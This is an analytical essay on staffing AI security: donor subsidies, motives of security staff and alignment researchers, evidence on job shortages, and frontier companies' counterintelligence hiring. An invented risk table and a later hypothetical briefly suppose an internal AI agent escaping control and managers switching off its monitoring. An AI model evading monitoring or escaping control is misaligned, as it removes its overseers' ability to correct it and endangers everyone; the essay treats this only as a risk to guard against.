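Donors who want more people in AI security would mostly waste their money by topping up the salaries of people who move to companies. The bank's engineer, the government analyst and the non-profit researcher would all earn more without a subsidy, so they already have good reason to move. The company researcher who joins a rival does lose money, but making up the loss would cost $325,000 a year, and the recipient might already be a millionaire. The hiring company benefits from the move and can better afford to pay for it.

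Training is a more promising use of the money. A researcher on $300,000 who stops work to study for three months gives up $75,000, and a fellowship at Anthropic's stipend of $3,850 a week would replace about $50,000 of that. The bigger obstacle is that the researcher might finish the course, fail every interview, and have neither the old job nor a new one. A researcher who did get the security post would earn $175,000 a year more, enough to recover the whole $75,000 in about five months even without the fellowship.

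A donor could therefore insure researchers against not finding a security job instead of paying everyone to study. Suppose ten researchers each take three months off and six find security jobs. Replacing all ten salaries would cost $750,000, while compensating only the four who don't find jobs would cost $300,000. The insurance might make some people search less hard, and it doesn't help anyone who lacks savings to live on in the meantime, so a donor might combine a modest stipend with a larger payment for those who don't find work.

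Even a well-designed grant will go partly to people who would have trained without it. If seven out of ten recipients of a $50,000 grant would have trained anyway, the donor spends $500,000 to change three decisions, or about $167,000 each. That may still be worth paying for an excellent candidate, but it is more than three times the size of the grant. Donors could reduce the cost per changed decision by favouring applicants with low incomes or dependants, for whom three months without pay is a serious problem.

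Donors can also pay for security jobs outside the companies. Organisations that test unreleased models hold valuable secrets, but non-profits cannot offer shares to attract security staff. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of its credit for running models. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and increased its spending on security. Ottenheimer puts the stolen credit at roughly $600,000, slightly more than METR would pay its cyberforensics specialist in a year.

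METR says it can raise what it needs, so extra donations may make little difference there. They could matter more at smaller organisations that cannot afford skilled staff. A donation big enough to fund a permanent post would probably do more good than a small rise in pay for people already in the field, since higher salaries can just move the same few experts from one worthy employer to another.

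Governments are harder for donors to help. American law generally bars outsiders from adding to a federal employee's salary for government work, so a donor usually cannot offer an analyst another $100,000 to stay. But a non-profit can sometimes employ a specialist and lend that person to an agency for a fixed period. This could allow a security engineer to spend two years in government if they want to but cannot live on the official salary.

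## Why people do this work and whom employers trust

Some people want a security job enough to accept less money for it, and others would refuse the same job at any realistic salary. Apart from pay, four motives explain most of the difference:

- Interest in the problems. The person enjoys the work itself, such as reconstructing an attack or explaining a strange result.
- Belief in a mission. The person wants something to happen in the world, or not to happen, and sees the job as a way to influence it.
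- Status among peers. The person wants respect from people who can judge the work.
- Stability. The person wants a secure income, tolerable hours and a clear career.

Most people have all four motives to some degree, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by what would make someone quit. An engineer who came for the problems leaves when the work becomes routine. One who believes in the mission may put up with years of routine, then resign over a reckless product launch. People who value stability start looking elsewhere after the first round of layoffs. People who value status lose the most by moving from research into security, because researchers earn status by publishing, while an engineer who stops a break-in often can't tell anyone outside the company.

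### How satisfied the two groups are

The largest survey of security professionals is the annual workforce study by ISC2 (2025), which collected 16,029 responses in July and August. Four-fifths of respondents felt passionate about their work, and 68% were satisfied with their current job. They seem more loyal to the profession than to their employers, since 78% planned to stay in security for the rest of their careers but only 66% expected to be with the same employer in two years.

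*The Life and Times of Cybersecurity Professionals, Volume VIII* (Marks, 2026) surveyed 380 members of ISSA, a professional association, and found that 47% had thought about leaving their job in the previous 12 to 18 months. Of those, 57% (about 27% of the whole sample) had also considered leaving the profession, most commonly because of stress. *Over Two-Thirds of Security Pros Say Cyber Is Getting Harder* (Muncaster, 2026) overstates this result by reporting that all 47% had considered leaving their role or the profession because of stress.

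Security staff also want their employers to take the work seriously. When Marks asked what determines job satisfaction, 39% chose their leaders' commitment to security, slightly more than chose competitive pay (35%). In a survey that Security Today (2026) reported, 73% of staff who believed their organisation treated security as a core priority were satisfied with their careers, compared with 19% of those who felt their department lacked backing. Contented people may judge their employers more kindly, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap. People who received small, regular pay rises were also more satisfied, whatever their total pay, which suggests that stability matters too.

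Evidence on alignment researchers is much thinner. Clearer Thinking, an organisation that makes free decision-making tools, ran the most recent survey of their working lives. The survey also covered people who work on problems such as animal welfare and climate change. Clearer Thinking's founder, Spencer Greenberg, told 80,000 Hours that about 60 to 110 people answered each question. Many reported burnout, guilt or difficulty switching off from work, but the invitation said the survey was about psychological challenges, so people who had them were probably more likely to reply. *What happens after we bring people into AI safety*, a first-hand account of a summer in an office shared by many AI safety organisations, also describes a fair amount of burnout.

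There is a little evidence about what attracts these people. Good Ancestors, an Australian charity, polled 139 professionals with expertise in AI safety and policy about their country's new AI Safety Institute. According to Cyber Daily's *Survey* (2026), respondents were most excited by the chance to do bold new work and have a global impact, and worried that bureaucracy would keep the best people away.

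| Question | Security professionals | Alignment researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied with current job | 68% (ISC2) | Apparently never asked |
| Exhaustion or burnout | 48% exhausted by keeping up with threats and technology; 47% often overwhelmed by workload (ISC2) | 59% reported burnout (Clearer Thinking, wider group) |
| Thought about leaving | 47% their job; about 27% the profession (Marks) | 45% had considered cutting back or leaving (Clearer Thinking, wider group) |
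| Staying in the field | 78% plan to, for the rest of their careers (ISC2) | 78% of early MATS alumni who replied were still in alignment in 2024 (Richards) |

The rows can't be compared fairly because the analysts who reported exhaustion and the researchers who reported burnout answered different questions, and one survey was about 200 times the size of the other. Surveys of alignment researchers mostly cover their beliefs. AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* reported that they generally doubted the field was on course to solve alignment, and CaML's *What is the alignment community thinking* covered controversies such as the value of benchmarks once models can recognise a test. Nobody seems to have surveyed security staff at frontier AI companies separately, or people who moved from alignment into security. It is therefore unclear which group is happier, or whether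 people who switch are happy.

### What each group would protect first

According to No Starch Press' *Practical AI Security*, a good threat model shows which attacks are most likely and most damaging for a given organisation. Most employers pay security staff to prevent breaches, fines and outages, so the staff focus on those harms. Alignment researchers tend to consider harm to everyone. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces their field to philosophical arguments about existential risk and describes the heavy influence of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In a survey of people due to attend a 2026 meeting on existential risk, 59 leaders and thinkers gave a median estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. People who think the risk is tiny rarely attend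 such meetings, but the estimate shows how seriously many in the field take it.

An invented example shows how much this can change a company's priorities. Expected loss is the chance of an event multiplied by its cost.

| Event | Chance per year | Cost to the company | Company's expected loss | Cost to everyone | Everyone's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thieves take customer data | 20% | $100 million | $20 million | $200 million | $40 million |
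| A state steals model weights | 2% | $500 million | $10 million | $50 billion | $1 billion |
| An internal AI agent escapes control | 0.1% | $2 billion | $2 million | $10 trillion | $10 billion |

The two rankings are exact opposites. A company cannot lose more than it is worth, so once a catastrophe is bad enough to wipe it out, a worse one adds nothing to its own expected loss. A security manager who follows the company's interest will therefore give too little weight to extreme events, even if every number in the table is right.

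But the numbers for extreme events are the least reliable, because there is no record of past escapes from which to estimate their likelihood. If the chance of an escape is a hundred times smaller than assumed, the expected loss to everyone falls to $100 million, a tenth of the loss from stolen weights. Security professionals have plenty of data on ordinary attacks. In the previous year, 40% of ISC2's respondents had encountered AI-assisted attempts to trick people, and 9% had encountered attempts to steal a model.

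In the first month, both people would probably do much the same work, such as closing old accounts and cutting unnecessary permissions, because it makes all three events less likely. For larger projects, the professional might next improve customer logins and prepare for an audit, while the researcher might want hardware limits on outgoing data and better monitoring of internal agents. The researcher might also want controls that bind the company's own executives, who give a conventional security team its orders. In the survey taken before the meeting on existential risk, 43 of the 59 wanted more effort on the danger that a small group uses AI to seize power.

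Some security professionals reject the researchers' priorities. Harriet Farlow, an Australian AI security specialist, argued in a conference talk that the profession's main concern should be AI security rather than AI safety, and pointed to attacks that already happen, such as hiding malicious code in open-source models. But not all professionals think like a bank's security staff. Farlow, who previously worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, told UNSW BusinessThink's *Harriet Farlow’s AI cybersecurity journey to startup leadership* that national security agencies took AI security extremely seriously in 2022, when most private organisations she spoke to had never heard of it. RAND also cites national security as a reason to protect frontier models. A veteran of a national security agency may care as much as any alignment researcher about states stealing models, though probably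 less about a model escaping by itself.

### The case for hiring people with a mission

Supporters of moving alignment researchers into security say that mission-driven people will stay in the job, accept less pay and concentrate on the worst cases. Zabel and Muehlhauser made a version of this argument in 2019. They expected people worried about global catastrophes to mind the drawbacks of such jobs less than equally skilled security experts would, and to work harder on defending against attacks by states.

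The evidence that they stay longer is weak. The two 78% figures in the table above aren't comparable, because one is an intention for a whole career and the other describes what people were doing a few years at most after a fellowship. Only 46% of the alumni answered, and those who had left the field had less reason to reply. Commitment to the mission can also make people leave, because a researcher who becomes convinced that a new project matters more to it will leave the security team. Employers can also earn loyalty from ordinary professionals by taking security seriously, if the gap between 73% and 19% is even partly due to the employer's behaviour.

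The argument that committed researchers would accept lower pay for security work is even weaker. METR has to offer its committed researchers high salaries, and many people who would take a pay cut to do research would not take one to manage encryption keys.

Concern for the worst cases is the best of the three arguments. The example above shows why somebody on the team should be thinking about harms that don't show up in the company's finances. This concern matters most in the few jobs that involve setting priorities, such as deciding which models need the strictest protection or what an internal agent may do. It is of little use to an analyst working through a queue of alerts, who may do the job worse if thoughts of catastrophe make a contractor's forgotten account seem trivial. A team of fifty might benefit a lot from having two or three people with this concern, but very little from adding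 twenty more.

### When conviction gets in the way

Research-minded people may dislike security work once they start it. The stresses that Marks's respondents named most often were an overwhelming workload, keeping up with other teams' new projects, fear of missing something, and constant emergencies. About two-thirds agreed that colleagues sometimes see security as an obstacle to new technology. 80,000 Hours' *AI security* presents the work as a chance to defend the technological frontier against thieves and spies with vast resources, which is accurate for some posts. But someone who joined for that reason may spend most of the week asking colleagues to install updates, and a strong belief in the mission doesn't make that interesting. A few months on loan to a security team would be a better test of whether someone likes the work than any interview.

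Other researchers refuse to work for frontier AI companies. They argue that the companies use safety work to justify building ever more capable models, and that one employee has little chance of changing a company's course. Security work can look even worse to them, because it protects the company's lead over its rivals. Zabel and Muehlhauser answer that theft could give the technology to malicious or careless people and speed up the race, leaving less time for alignment research.

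Settling this disagreement would require knowing whether the likely thieves are more reckless than the company, and whether better security would let the company slow down or make it confident enough to speed up. Neither is known, and the answers may differ between companies. A researcher who thinks every frontier company is reckless can still work on security for a government institute or an independent evaluator, or help write public standards.

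Zabel and Muehlhauser wanted discreet people who were comfortable doing confidential work for long periods. But someone who believes a company's secret could affect everyone's survival has a stronger reason to reveal it than someone who sees it as ordinary commercial property.

Security professionals have convictions too. According to *Society, Sacrifice, and Realistic Attack Scenarios* (Pandagle, 2026), Farlow built her company, Mileva Security Labs, without venture capital to avoid pressure to put short-term profit ahead of long-term security. A former intelligence officer may object just as strongly to a company that sells to the wrong government. An employer that rejected everyone with strong beliefs would lose many of its best candidates from both groups.

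Commitment may also make people harder to bribe. Intelligence officers often sort the reasons for betraying secrets into money, ideology, coercion and ego. Someone who turned down a much better salary to prevent an AI catastrophe is unlikely to sell model weights for cash. But the same person may be easier to recruit through ideology. A foreign agent could, for instance, pose as a journalist or safety campaigner and ask for documents that would "warn the public". Commitment doesn't protect against threats to an employee's family, and a person who wants to be the one who saved the world may be unusually open to flattery. An employer should therefore treat commitment as protection against bribery only, and give a committed employee no more unsupervised access than anyone else.

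### An employee who thinks the employer is dangerous

Suppose a detection engineer finds in the logs that managers have switched off monitoring of an internal AI agent to meet a deadline, although the company has publicly promised that such monitoring is always on. The engineer reports this, and a manager replies that the risk is small and that monitoring will resume in two weeks.

An employee who cares only about the salary may drop the matter, which is the worst response if the danger is real. An employee who fears a catastrophe may want to send the logs to a newspaper or shut the agent down without permission. Security staff have more power to take such steps than most employees, because they can see the evidence and often control the defences.

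The engineer should first take the complaint above the manager, in writing, to the chief security officer or the board. If the company does nothing, the engineer should get legal advice and then go to a regulator, since the law in many places protects reports to the authorities better than leaks to the press. The report can describe the broken promise without including raw logs, which might show an attacker how the company detects intruders. Copying the weights or weakening the defences to prove a point would be inexcusable, because real thieves could exploit it.

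Going to the press is harder to judge. The case for it is strongest when the danger is immediate and every official route has failed. But the engineer may be missing something, such as a second monitor run by another team, and people can usually give this kind of warning only once before they lose their access. I expect most reasonable people would wait, given a two-week gap and a board that has not yet replied.

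Companies can make this situation less likely to end badly by giving staff a way to report dangers to someone outside the management chain who has the power to stop a project, and by requiring two people to approve any drastic action. They can also ask applicants what they would do. An applicant who promises to stay silent whatever happens is less believable than one who can explain whom they would tell first.

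### Whom hiring managers trust

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) reports what 38 people who run leading AI safety organisations look for in new staff. They strongly advised applicants to publish their work so that employers can see they are capable, proactive and reasonable. Several thought that a talented person, or someone with one to three years of relevant experience, could learn enough about AI from a short course or fellowship to be hired for posts outside technical AI research. They found it hardest to recruit chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who understand AI. They did not list security specialists, though they may have few security posts to fill.

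Personal recommendations count for even more than published work. When MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025, they most valued having worked with the candidate or a strong endorsement from a trusted colleague. They have too few senior people to supervise weak hires, and they have learned to ignore recommendations from professors who praise every student highly. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that managers also want people who can lead work independently and care deeply about AI risk.

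These signals carry over poorly to security. A mentor who has worked with a fellow for three months can vouch for the fellow's research judgement but probably knows nothing about their debts or how they behave during an intrusion. A head of security may never have heard of the mentor. Security professionals who apply to AI safety organisations have little published work to show, because their best work is often confidential. For a researcher who wants to move into security, the most useful reference would come from a security engineer they had worked with, perhaps to build a sealed environment for testing untrusted models.

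## What companies and governments already hire, and whether staff are short

A good reference only helps if somebody has a post to fill. People who urge researchers to move into security usually say that the field is short of staff, and employers have said so for years. They can mean at least three different things:

- Unfilled posts. An employer has the money for a post, offers the going wage, and still cannot find anyone suitable within a reasonable time.
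- Unfunded posts. Managers say they need more people, but nobody has given them the money to hire.
- Rare skills. Too few people can do one particular kind of work, however many applicants there are for security jobs in general.

Suppose a bank's head of security thinks the team needs 12 people, has a budget for 10 and employs 8. The bank has two unfilled posts and two unfunded ones. It may also depend on one engineer who understands the hardware that stores its encryption keys. If only a few hundred people in the country know that hardware, the bank also has a rare-skill problem, though it may not notice until the engineer resigns. In a survey, the head of security would report all three problems as a staff shortage.

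The going wage matters because almost any employer can create a vacancy by offering too little. If a bank offers $90,000 for work that other banks pay $150,000 for, its unfilled posts are not evidence about the supply of engineers. Higher pay does less to reduce a shortage when the skill is rare, at least until more people have learned it.

### Most security teams lack money

ISC2's 2025 workforce survey found that 33% of respondents worked for organisations without the resources to staff their teams adequately, and that 29% of organisations could not afford people with the skills they needed. The figures come from separate questions and can't be added together, because the two groups presumably overlap. The 33% is clear evidence of unfunded posts, while the 29% is also partly evidence of rare skills, since a skill that is easy to find is seldom too expensive.

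Among respondents, 36% reported budget cuts at their organisations and 24% reported layoffs, both down one percentage point from a year earlier. Layoffs on that scale are hard to reconcile with a general shortage of applicants, though some of those laid off will have lacked the skills that other employers needed or lived too far from the vacancies.

The best-known figure for the shortage comes from ISC2's 2024 study, which estimated that organisations worldwide needed 4.8 million more people to be properly secure. The estimate includes people organisations could not afford to pay, so it is not a count of vacancies. Closing the gap would have meant nearly doubling the profession's workforce of 5.5 million.

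ISC2 gave no estimate of the worker shortage when it announced the 2025 results. Its acting chief executive, Debra Taylor, said the most pressing concern "isn't headcount but skills". By then 59% of respondents reported critical or significant skill needs, and 88% said a skills shortage had already had at least one serious consequence for their organisation. ISC2 sells certificates in security skills, so it has some interest in this conclusion, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as a serious consequence. Still, their answers fit the budget figures better than the old estimate of millions of missing workers did.

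More recent reports also suggest that money is a constraint. ISACA's *Cyber Teams Stretched Too Thin as Attacks Intensify and Budgets Shrink* (2026), from another professional association, found in September that 38% of European IT professionals were seeing more attacks than a year earlier. SecurityInfoWatch's *AI Drives Cybersecurity Investment as Security Budgets Remain Nearly Flat* (2026) reported the same month that AI had become the main reason for new spending. When Cisco asked 8,000 security leaders to pick up to three investment priorities for the next two years, 36% chose AI-powered defence and 25% chose people. If budgets stay flat and companies buy AI tools first, they have less money left for salaries.

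Employers also struggle to keep skilled security staff, as Shepherd (2026) reported in November in *‘Idealistic but passive’ boards putting firms at greater risk of cyber attack*. Turnover creates vacancies even when the profession as a whole has enough people. Three-quarters of ISC2's respondents expected to stay with their employer for the next 12 months. If the remaining quarter of the profession's 5.5 million people all changed employers, they would leave about 1.4 million vacancies and fill the same number elsewhere.

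### American job adverts fell while G7 adverts rose

Job adverts are a better guide to funded posts than surveys, because an employer that advertises usually has the money to hire. But the two most recent counts conflict. *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026), by the security recruitment firm CyberSN, counted 235,786 adverts in the United States in the first nine months of the year, the lowest total in four years. The AI Workforce Consortium, a group of companies that Cisco founded, found growth in adverts across the G7 economies, which include the United States.

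| Count | Period | Compared with | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSN, US | January–September 2025 | Same months of 2024 | +31% |
| CyberSN, US | October–December 2025 | Same months of 2024 | −23% |
| CyberSN, US | January–September 2026 | Same months of 2025 | −26% |
| CyberSN, US | January–September 2026 | Same months of 2024 | −4% |
| Cisco, G7 | April–September 2025 | Same months of 2024 | +6.8% |
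| Cisco, G7 | October 2025–March 2026 | Same months a year earlier | +9.5% |

The 26% fall in job adverts looks dramatic partly because 2025 was such a strong year (Zorz, 2026, *The cyber talent shortage?*). Adverts are only about 4% below their 2024 level. The fall also seems to have stopped. The totals for the first three quarters of 2026 were within 1.5% of one another (Coker, 2026, *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low*).

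The different dates do not explain why the two counts disagree, though. CyberSN's yearly totals imply that American adverts fell by about 23% in the last three months of 2025, and they stayed below the previous year's level from January to March. Cisco's G7 figure rose by 9.5% over the same six months. If the United States had half of all G7 adverts and they fell by 23%, adverts in the other six countries would have had to rise by about 42% for the G7 total to rise by 9.5%.

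That seems unlikely. Much of the difference probably comes instead from how each group counts job adverts. CyberSN takes its adverts from the data provider JobSpikr and sorts them by the work they describe, while the G7 figures come from the job site Indeed. CyberSN's count also swings much more from year to year. The safest reading is that demand for security staff is neither collapsing nor booming.

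A fall in adverts is compatible with ISC2's finding that many teams are too small, because a manager with no budget doesn't advertise. Deidre Diamond, CyberSN's chief executive, told Zorz that when a senior executive leaves, companies often put security posts on hold until the successor has set new priorities. While a post is on hold, the company still needs someone to fill it, but the vacancy isn't counted. Diamond was explaining a 39% drop in adverts for chief information security officers, but the same could happen to more junior posts.

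### Employers want experience

In the G7 figures, adverts with a junior title grew by 5.9%, after shrinking slightly in the previous half-year. They grew more slowly than the market and much more slowly than adverts with a senior title, which rose by 65%. Press coverage of the figures was gloomy about newcomers, and SiliconANGLE's *AI skills in cybersecurity job postings doubled as junior hiring stalls* (2026) describes this slower growth as a stall.

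Job titles are a crude measure of seniority, because more than nine in ten of the G7 adverts had neither a junior title (0.7%) nor a senior one (6.7%). Adverts with senior titles still probably accounted for between 30% and 46% of all the growth, depending on which year the 6.7% refers to. In the United States, CyberSN classified 9.5% of adverts as entry-level, but the share varied widely by type of work. It was nearly a quarter in governance, risk and compliance, and 7.3% in defence, the category that covers the engineers and analysts who run security controls.

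Employers are also unsure what they want from a beginner. Cisco asked the same 8,000 leaders which abilities were hardest to find in entry-level candidates. Experience with AI agents came first at 49%, but technical security depth (48%) and human skills such as communication (45%) were too close behind for the order to mean much. An alignment researcher would bring experience with AI agents but often lack technical security depth.

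A few specialities are growing quickly while the rest of the American market shrinks. Adverts for research roles rose by 26%, the only increase among CyberSN's ten categories. According to Coker, adverts for AI security engineers rose by 268%, from about 650 to about 2,400, but that is still only 1% of the total. Adverts for penetration testers fell by nearly half.

Some of the 2,400 may be ordinary security jobs with a new title. In CyberSN's data, the share of all adverts that mention AI fell from 15.1% to 14.6% over the year, which would be surprising if demand for AI skills were rising everywhere. Cisco found that the G7 share had doubled to 28.5%, so the two counts disagree here too. American adverts that require AI skills offer a median salary 14.9% higher than security adverts in general. That could be because those skills are rare, though the posts may also be more senior.

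### Frontier companies are hiring spy-catchers

Frontier AI companies have much more money than the typical employer in these surveys. Their clearest burst of hiring is in counterintelligence, the work of detecting and stopping spies. Ma relays counts that Reuters compiled from Revelio Labs' workforce data:

| Company | Hired in 2024 | Hired in 2025 | Hired in 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
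| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | Not given | 9 | 22 |
| Nvidia (chipmaker) | Not given | Not given | 16 |

Hiring more than doubled at both AI companies before the end of the year. The totals are approximate because Revelio relies largely on online career profiles, which former spies tend to use less than other people do. Revelio also has to decide which jobs count as counterintelligence when companies describe them as insider risk, threat intelligence or security.

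Several of the well-known people in the coverage are board members or advisers who don't do the daily work of these teams, such as investigating suspicious logins. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the NSA, on its board in 2024. Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, to an advisory council in 2025. Such people can help the companies get access to officials in Washington and tell executives which threats to take seriously.

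The companies have also hired people for daily security work. Constantin cites a *Financial Times* report from November 2026 that OpenAI had recruited from the CIA, and that Anthropic had recruited from American intelligence agencies to monitor its own staff. Aristedes Mahairas, OpenAI's head of corporate security since August 2025, spent nearly 24 years at the FBI.

Most of the year's recruits must have joined before October 2026, so the companies were already worried when an obvious reason for the demand emerged. That month, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of planting a listening device in one of the company's conference rooms, and the Justice Department alleged that the engineer had been in contact with a member of the Saudi royal family.

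Christopher Falkenberg also told Reuters that demand "outstrips the supply of people with relevant experience", but he sells security services and benefits when clients believe this. The hiring counts partly contradict his claim, since Anthropic found 33 people at the wages it was offering. The counts do not show how many more it wanted, or whether it settled for weaker candidates.

The three companies together hired 71 people in under a year. Losing that many people would barely affect a workforce of millions of security workers, but it would be noticeable in the few government units that hunt foreign spies in technology companies. Only those units and a handful of similar employers can train replacements, which takes years.

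### How long the posts stay open

Knowing how long adverts stay up would help to show whether employers are struggling to fill posts or growing rapidly. In one possible sign of difficulty, OpenAI advertised for a senior global security investigator in February 2026 and, according to Ma, was still looking for one in November. The requirements were fairly broad, as applicants' eight years of experience could be in counterintelligence, insider risk, forensic investigation, cybersecurity or supply-chain security.

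If OpenAI was advertising a single job, it had failed to fill it for nine months while offering up to $500,000. But it may have hired somebody in the spring and wanted another, or left the advert up to see who applied. Denain and Hutcheson also point out that a team with 20 openings could be large and growing, or might not exist yet.

The same problem affects the 38 openings in OpenAI's two security teams, because the adverts don't show how many people already work there. If the teams have 400 people, the company could be doing little more than replacing leavers. If they have 80, it is trying to expand its security staff by almost half and probably cannot train everyone at once.

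Outsiders also cannot see unfunded positions at these companies. If a head of security asks for 60 people and gets approval for 38, the other 22 positions do not appear on a careers page. Wealthy companies can refuse such requests as easily as poor ones can, especially when the same money would buy more computing power.

### Governments need the same people

Governments compete for some of the same specialists but usually offer much lower salaries. The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test advanced models, so they need people who can judge what an attacker could do with one. The British institute mostly advertises for researchers, but at civil-service salaries it probably has more trouble finding engineers to protect its own computers.

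American demand for people to test models may come in bursts. According to Cisco, an executive order of June 2026 lets developers give the government access to an advanced model for up to 30 days before release. Government testers then have to finish within that time, and CAISI is an obvious candidate for the work. If three companies prepare releases at the same time, a team of the usual size will have three times the work, and perhaps much less afterwards.

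Emergencies make staff shortages worse. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) examines how the American government could bring in technical experts during an AI-related national security crisis, and classifies the talent it might need. It considers crises involving defence, cyber attacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and recommends flexible capacity because nobody can predict which will happen. A reserve of outside experts would be much cheaper than employing them all permanently, but in a cyber crisis the best reservists may work for the companies under attack and be unable to leave.

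While governments looked for AI specialists, the United States was also losing cyber staff. By press accounts, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, lost about 1,000 people, nearly a third of its workforce, in the first half of 2025. Many accepted offers to resign. The networks still needed protection, so the cuts mostly left necessary posts unfunded.

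The cuts should also have made recruitment easier for companies, though not everyone who left is a potential recruit. Many of CISA's staff advised other organisations or coordinated responses to attacks, and some of those who left will have retired. If one in twenty of those who left could help to defend a frontier AI company against a state, that would be 50 people, close to the 55 whom Anthropic and OpenAI hired for counterintelligence in 2026. But most of those 50 would know how to defend networks and few would have investigated spies, so they would suit different posts from the counterintelligence ones.

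At least one foreign government has also tried to recruit technologists displaced from the US government. Zero Day's *UAE Recruiting US Personnel Displaced by DOGE to Work on AI* describes an offer to the Defense Digital Service, a Pentagon technology team that lost its staff during the cuts. Al Rashidi, a general from the United Arab Emirates, proposed to the team's head, Hay, that the whole team move to Abu Dhabi and work on AI for the defence ministry there. The general wrote from a Hotmail address, and one worker took the message seriously only because it came through the defence attaché's office. This one case is little evidence of where most former officials went, but it suggests that a specialist who leaves the American government won't necessarily join an American company.

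### Which shortage exists where

The table gives the most likely kind of shortage in each of the six job families. The judgements for ordinary employers are based on more data. Those for frontier AI companies combine hiring counts with the requirements in the companies' job adverts.

| Job family | Ordinary employers | Frontier AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure and product security | Mainly unfunded posts | Rare skills: experienced engineers who have protected very large systems |
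| Detection, response and threat intelligence | Mainly unfunded posts, with few openings for beginners | Rare skills: people who have tracked state attackers |
| Insider risk and physical security | Little evidence of any shortage | Rare skills in counterintelligence, probably with some unfilled posts |
| Hardware, datacentre and cryptographic security | Probably rare skills | Probably rare skills |
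| Model-facing security | Rare skills, in a small but growing number of posts | Rare skills: people who know both security and models |
| Security policy and standards | Perhaps some unfunded posts | Little sign of a shortage in compliance; rare skills in technical standards |

At frontier companies, the evidence of a staff shortage is strongest for insider risk, where hiring, advertised pay and the long search for an investigator all suggest one. A shortage seems less likely in physical security, because companies can recruit from a large supply of former police officers and soldiers.

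The best evidence on infrastructure staffing is Chaver's report of a shortage of mid-career engineers. Thousands of other engineers could fill a less demanding post, so a frontier company that cannot find its ideal candidate can either wait or hire a good engineer from a bank and accept a slower start.

Of the job families, hardware has the least evidence, though the case that its skills are rare is perhaps the most intuitive. Few people understand both chip design and attacks on chips, and those who do have other job options. In March 2026, OpenAI had 21 openings connected with designing its own chips, according to Denain and Hutcheson, so a company's hardware security team may have to compete for engineers with the company's own chip design team.

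Model-facing security has few experienced people because the work is new. As a rough guide to the size of the market, Cisco found only 197 job adverts across the G7 in the year to March 2026 for a related role, forensic investigators with AI skills, who work out what happened after an AI system fails or is attacked. METR's cyberforensics post is a similar job. A market that small can go from a shortage to a surplus within a year if a few fellowships start training people for it at the same time.

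Compliance is the easiest part of security to enter and probably the least short of people. Its share of American security job adverts has grown from 9.4% to 14.8% since 2023, but Zorz attributes much of the gain to adverts for lawyers who specialise in privacy and security. Few people can write technical standards for frontier AI, because the work requires understanding datacentres, state attackers and model training well enough to know which rules would work. The organisations that write these standards are often small non-profits, which may find a suitable person but lack the money to hire them.

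## Security work that ordinary hiring leaves undone

Some security work never becomes a vacancy because no organisation has a good enough reason to pay for it. In some cases, most of the benefit goes to people outside the firm that would have to pay, as when a company stops a foreign state from stealing its model weights. In the others, the work has no customer yet. For example, a device that lets one government check what another is doing in its datacentres has no obvious buyer until governments agree to such checks.

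### Why companies stop short of protection against states

A company that wants to maximise profit should spend on security until another dollar saves it less than a dollar in expected losses. The economists Gordon and Loeb modelled this decision in 2002. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), a paper on AI and security spending, cites the model's best-known result, that the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without the protection. The result assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before.

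In the earlier hypothetical of a state stealing weights, the expected annual loss was $10 million for the company and $1 billion for everyone combined. By Gordon and Loeb's rule, the company should spend at most $3.7 million a year to prevent the theft, enough to employ about eight engineers with total pay of $475,000 each. The limit would be $368 million a year if the rule were applied to everyone's losses.

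The model also assumes that the attacker doesn't react. A criminal who meets a good defence may move on to an easier victim, but a state that wants one particular AI model will look for another way in. Half a defence against a state may therefore achieve very little, which gives a company even less reason to start building one.

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) apply similar reasoning to the top of RAND's scale. They think private investment could take companies to SL3 in about a year and to SL4 in two or three. They expect SL5 to take at least five years and to require government help, because each extra layer costs much more than the last while the benefits spread across society. Companies also can't provide some of what SL5 requires, such as counterintelligence support and officially protected sites. Even a company with unlimited money might not be able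 to buy what it needs. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* reports that some experts think today's commercial products cannot keep states out of any internet-connected system.

Critics of regulation reply that companies already have strong reasons to protect themselves. War on the Rocks (2025) attributes this view to AI companies, their lobbyists and some policymakers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), sets out the case: the companies own valuable secrets, care about their reputations, have plenty of money and have published security commitments. The study also notes that a company may hold back on security if it thinks its rivals are doing the same, since the extra work would slow it down.

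Commercial incentives probably explain why the leading companies have reached about SL3. But these incentives are limited, because a theft usually wouldn't ruin the company. The owner still has the model after someone copies it, and the copy is out of date within a year or so. The published plans are consistent with this. According to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't planning to secure*, the highest level in Google DeepMind's safety framework in 2025 was roughly SL4, and that was only a recommendation.

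Other industries have faced the same problem. Mitch and colleagues studied seven American security regimes and found that an industry can sometimes solve it without government. Card companies wrote their own security standard after widespread fraud. Electricity companies also tried voluntary rules, but some ignored them, and Congress made the rules enforceable in 2005, two years after the largest blackout in the grid's history. Chemical plants are a closer parallel to frontier AI, because most of the harm from a theft or attack could fall on the neighbours. The government set security standards for high-risk plants, but its legal authority to enforce them expired in 2023.

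### Chaver's list of neglected problems

The best-known attempt to find neglected security work in AI is Chaver's review for Coefficient Giving, published some time between November 2025 and mid-February 2026. Chaver listed the main kinds of work that might reduce catastrophic risks and organisations doing each kind, then estimated how many people at each organisation contributed. Chaver calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and presents the conclusions as a personal view.

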